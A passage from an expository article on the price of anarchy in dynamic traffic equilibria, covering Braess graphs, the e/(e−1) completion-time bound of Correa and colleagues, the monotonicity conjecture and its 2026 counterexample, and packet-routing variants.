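On the roads with capacities 100 and 1, the queue takes 900 units of time to reach its full length. By then 90,900 units of traffic have departed, and the last of them arrives at time 910, compared with about 901 under the planner's routing. On the k-th Braess graph, the queues grow for k(k + 1) units of time and lengthen each trip by k. Larger graphs therefore have longer trips relative to the optimum, but the delay is a smaller share of the total duration.

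The result is similar when travellers are indivisible. On the Braess graph with 22 vertices, the worst equilibrium that Scarsini and colleagues constructed has 21 times the optimal latency. But the last traveller of generation 212, the first in the steady state, arrives at step 233 instead of step 213, about 9% later.

### Arrivals within a time window

The throughput price of anarchy compares how much traffic arrives within a fixed time window. David Gale showed in 1959 that a single plan can maximise the arrivals by every moment, so the same plan also minimises completion time. Koch and Skutella proved that the throughput ratio has no upper bound, whereas researchers long conjectured that a small constant bounds the completion-time ratio. Koch and Skutella also showed that both ratios equal 1 if every edge has transit time 0.

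Correa and colleagues describe a family of networks, taken from Koch's doctoral thesis, that can illustrate the difference. The three-vertex network has the familiar access road, two exits and direct road. The capacities and transit times are chosen to make the throughput ratio large.

| Road | Transit time | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Access road | 0 | 10 |
| Fast exit | 0 | 1 |
| Slow exit | 90 | 9 |
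| Direct road | 99 | 90 |

Traffic enters at rate 100. At first everyone takes the access road and the fast exit, and traffic reaches the destination at rate 1. Someone who departs at time 1 waits 9 on the access road and 90 at the fast exit, so her trip takes 99, the same as on the other two routes. By time 100, only 100 units have reached the destination.

The planner uses all three routes from the start. By time 100 the fast exit has delivered 100 units, the slow exit 9 · 10 = 90 and the direct road 90 · 1 = 90. The total is 280, so the throughput ratio is 2.8. Extending the network by the same pattern, with each new capacity ten times the last, adds 0.9 to the ratio for each further vertex on the fast route.

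The loss is small when measured by completion time. In equilibrium, traffic arrives at rate 100 from time 100 on, because everyone who departed after time 1 had three equally good routes. The missing 180 units therefore arrive within 1.8 units of time, and a group of 280 units finishes at time 101.8 instead of 100. The ratio of completion times is largest for a group of 100 units, which finishes at time 100 in equilibrium and at time 91 under the planner, a ratio of 1.10.

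### Where the factor e/(e − 1) comes from

The main theorem of Correa and colleagues bounds the completion time on every network with one source and one destination, on one condition. The planner's best plan may use a lower inflow than the available rate d, because slow routes are not worth opening for a small amount of traffic. The condition is that the equilibrium has the same inflow as the planner's plan. Then

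T_EQ ≤ T_OPT / (1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵐ) ≤ e/(e − 1) · T_OPT,

where m is the largest number of vertices on any route, e is about 2.718 and e/(e − 1) is about 1.58.

The proof first compares the two completion times through the queues. The last traveller departs at time M/d, and her trip decides T_EQ. Under the planner, the completion time is M/d plus the average transit time of the routes in the plan, by Ford and Fulkerson's construction. None of those routes would be quicker for the last traveller than her own, so on each of them transit time plus waiting is at least the length of her trip. Averaging over the planner's routes gives

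T_EQ − T_OPT ≤ Q/d,

where Q is the total volume of the queues she would find if she reached every edge as early as possible. On the roads with times 1 and 3 the queue has volume 2 and the inflow is 2, which gives the delay of 1 found above.

What remains is to show that Q cannot be too large. On parallel roads, suppose that the travellers who depart within one unit of time arrive over y units. Each queued road then receives y times what it lets out, so a share 1 − 1/y of the departing traffic adds to the queues. Since (y − 2)² ≥ 0, this share is at most y/4. Over the whole departure period, y adds up to the growth in arrival time, which is at most T_EQ. Hence Q is at most d · T_EQ/4, the delay is at most a quarter of T_EQ, and

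T_EQ ≤ (4/3) · T_OPT.

The proof of the 4/3 bound for static games with affine delays uses the same inequality.

On longer routes, traffic can meet several queues, and each one spreads it out further. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the factor 1/4 then becomes (1 − 1/m)ᵐ for routes with m vertices, which rises towards 1/e ≈ 0.37 as m grows. The bound is 4/3 for routes with two vertices, about 1.42 for three and about 1.54 for ten.

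Correa and colleagues show that none of these values can be lower. In the example for two vertices, one road has no transit time, the other has transit time 1, and both have capacity 1. Two units of traffic enter at rate 2. In equilibrium, everyone takes the short road, and the last traveller departs at time 1, waits 1 unit of time and arrives at time 2. The planner sends half a unit of traffic along the long road and finishes at time 1.5.

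For three vertices, the extreme case is again the network with an access road and two exits, but with more moderate capacities. With 2.25 units entering at rate 2.25, the access road has capacity 1.5 and the fast exit has capacity 1, and neither has any transit time. The slow exit has capacity 0.5 and transit time 0.75, and the direct road has capacity 0.75 and transit time 1.25. The last traveller waits 0.5 on the access road and 0.75 at the fast exit, and arrives at time 2.25. The planner finishes at about 1.58, so the ratio of completion times is 27/19, about 1.42. At the same inflow, this network has a long-run latency ratio of about 2.14.

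### Narrowing the roads or the entrance

Bhaskar, Fleischer and Anshelevich had already obtained the factor e/(e − 1) in 2011 by letting a manager reduce the edge capacities. The manager computes the planner's best plan and lowers each edge's capacity to the rate at which that plan uses it. In the reduced network, the equilibrium finishes within e/(e − 1) times the planner's completion time in the original network.

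The manager can close bad routes entirely. Suppose 4 units of traffic enter the four-vertex Braess network at rate 2. The planner sends half along each outer route and finishes at time 3. In equilibrium, traffic enters the middle road, queues form on s→v and w→t, and the last traveller arrives at time 4. Because the planner never uses the middle road, the manager reduces its capacity to zero, and the equilibrium then also finishes at time 3.

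Correa and colleagues' guarantee requires less intervention, because the planner needs to control only the inflow. In the Braess example the ratio remains 4/3, since the planner already uses the full rate of 2. They mention the metered ramps on many motorways, where traffic lights limit the rate at which cars can enter. Narrowing every road is harder in practice, and Dahlmeier and colleagues note that the necessary reductions in capacity can be large.

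Without any control, the theorem still gives a bound, but only if the inflow is less than e times the planner's. If it is r times the planner's, the ratio is at most 1/(1 − r/e), which is about 2.2 for r = 1.5 and 3.8 for r = 2. The bound grows to infinity as r approaches e.

### The monotonicity conjecture

Correa and colleagues conjectured that, for a fixed network and a fixed amount of traffic, the completion time in equilibrium never rises when the inflow rate does. If they are right, the theorem's bound also covers equilibria whose inflow exceeds the planner's. Lowering the inflow of such an equilibrium to the planner's rate would not make it finish earlier, and by the theorem the slower equilibrium would finish within e/(e − 1) times the optimum. The original equilibrium would therefore meet the same bound, since the best plan never used the extra inflow and the optimum does not change.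 The price of anarchy for all networks would then be exactly e/(e − 1).

The conjecture sounds obvious and is easy to check on two roads. With 10 units of traffic and roads with transit times 1 and 3, equilibrium traffic uses only the short road in one phase, arriving at rate 1, and both roads in another.

| Inflow rate | Traffic in the first phase | Arrival rate in the second phase | Completion time |
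|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 9.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 7.5 |

The completion time is 1 for the first arrival, plus each phase's traffic divided by its arrival rate. A faster inflow shortens it in two ways. It raises the arrival rate in the second phase until the roads are full. The queue on the short road also fills after less traffic has entered, so the long road is in use for more of the 10 units.

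In general, only the first of these effects is certain. For a given set of quickest routes and queues, a higher inflow never lowers the arrival rate. But it can also change how much traffic belongs to each phase, and if more traffic falls into a phase with slow arrivals, the sum can increase. Correa and colleagues ruled this out on chains of parallel paths, where a phase ends only because a new road opens, never because a queue empties.

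Joining networks end to end is also difficult because the second network's inflow is the first one's outflow. On the network with an access road and two exits, trips can become longer and then shorter, and while they get shorter, traffic arrives faster than it departed. Dahlmeier and colleagues add a road after such a network, with capacity equal to the network's inflow. The short burst leaves a permanent queue on this road, although any extra capacity would eventually clear it.

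Chen and colleagues avoided such bursts by considering only networks in which roads may merge but never split after the source, and chains of these networks. They proved that if one inflow is at least as high as another at every moment until the higher one ends, the same is true of the arrivals. This property is stronger than the conjecture and holds for inflows that rise in steps as well as for constant ones. The arrivals from one network in a chain are the inflow to the next, so the property holds for the whole chain. Many series-parallel networks lie outside this class.

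### The counterexample of 2026

José Correa, who had proposed the conjecture with Cristi and Oosterwijk, disproved it for general networks in a manuscript of 4 October 2026, *A counterexample to the monotonicity conjecture for dynamic equilibria in flows over time*. Earlier computational experiments had supported it. Dahlmeier and colleagues report that the question remains open for series-parallel networks. The counterexample does not affect the proof by Chen and colleagues.

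Therefore, on some network, the same traffic finishes later if it enters faster. A metered ramp there could make the last car arrive earlier by holding cars back at the entrance. The planner in the theorem of Correa and colleagues gains from the same kind of control. Until October 2026, that control might have seemed to be there only to make the proof easier.

The conjecture was sufficient for the general bound but not necessary, so the counterexample does not show that any network has a ratio above e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. To exceed that ratio, the equilibrium at the higher inflow would have to take more than 1.58 times as long as the planner's flow, and an equilibrium can get slower as the inflow rises without coming near that limit.

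It does remove the only known way to prove a bound for all networks. *Long-term Behavior of Nash Flows over Time with Tolls*, from November 2026, states that bounds for general networks are known only if some of the capacities may be adjusted, and a limit on the inflow amounts to such an adjustment at the source. Nobody has shown that the ratio is bounded by a constant when the inflow is unrestricted. A weaker version of the conjecture would be enough to prove this. If raising the inflow never delayed completion by more than a constant factor c, the argument above would still give a price of anarchy of at most c · e/(e − 1).

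The lower bound also still holds, so the worst-case ratio over all networks is at least e/(e − 1). In the extreme examples of Correa and colleagues, the planner uses the full inflow, so the ratios in those examples do not depend on the conjecture. The refutation does not settle whether the worst case is higher.

### Packets that all start together

Schmand and colleagues measure completion time for indivisible data packets. All the packets are at the source at time 0, rather than departing in generations, and one packet can start along each edge per step. The networks are chains of parallel roads, and the equilibria are UFR equilibria, as in the game of Scarsini and colleagues. The packets reach every junction in order of priority, so the completion time is the latency of the lowest-priority packet.

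On a single set of parallel roads, the long-run price of anarchy has no upper limit, but any number of selfish packets that start together will finish as soon as possible, because each takes the earliest exit time still free. In a chain, the first link releases the packets gradually, so in the later links they behave like travellers who arrive over time.

Suppose 20 packets start together. The first link has two roads of 1 step, so two packets reach the junction at each of the steps 1 to 10. The second link has a road of 1 step and a road of 11 steps. The short road lets out one packet per step, so its queue grows by one each step. Every packet still arrives sooner by the short road, except the last, which arrives at step 21 on either road. A planner sends one packet of each of the first five pairs along the long road. These arrive at steps 12 to 16, and the other 15 arrive by the short road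 at steps 2 to 16, so the last packets arrive at step 16 instead of step 21.

The ratio is 21/16, or about 1.31, in both the best and the worst equilibrium. If the long road takes g steps more than the short one and 2g packets start, the ratio approaches 4/3 as g grows. With more links, Schmand and colleagues construct chains on which even the best equilibrium's ratio approaches at least e/(e − 1). They also prove that no equilibrium on any chain takes more than twice as long as the optimum. The price of anarchy for packets on chains is therefore between about 1.58 and 2.

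Their chains of parallel roads also work as examples for continuous traffic. The monotonicity conjecture holds on such chains, so e/(e − 1) is an upper bound for every inflow, and the examples show that it is the exact price of anarchy of this class. A single set of parallel roads has a price of anarchy of 4/3, so joining sets end to end makes the worst case worse. For long-run latency, by contrast, a chain is never worse than its worst set.

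A few indifferent travellers cause the whole long-run loss on the Braess graphs, but on chains a large part of the loss in completion time comes from packets that strictly prefer to queue. Recommendations to indifferent packets would not recover that part.

### Deadlines and queues that block other roads

All the bounds so far assume that travellers care only about arriving early. *Bicriteria Nash Flows over Time* (2021) considers travellers who minimise their costs but must arrive before a deadline. In this model, neither the throughput ratio nor the completion-time ratio has an upper bound in general.

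Completion time at equilibrium can be far longer than the planner's because travellers with a deadline have no reason to arrive sooner than they must. Suppose traffic enters for one minute and has to arrive within 100 minutes. A toll road takes 1 minute, a free road takes 99, and each has room for everyone. All travellers take the free road, and the last of them arrives after exactly 100 minutes. The planner sends everyone along the toll road, and the last traveller arrives after 2 minutes. The ratio is 50 in this example, and it can grow without limit if the free road is slower and the deadline later.

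Long queues on real roads take up space and can block the roads behind them, an effect known as spillback. Ziemke, Sering and Nagel give an example of a network with one source, one destination and a constant inflow in which traffic with spillback never reaches a steady state and the equilibrium goes through infinitely many phases. The long-run average latency then has to account for fluctuations that never die out, which the lim sup in the definitions of Scarsini and colleagues allows for. Completion time is still well defined for any fixed amount of traffic, but the argument that its ratio tends to 1 relies on trips that stop getting longer, and with spillback one would have to prove this separately.
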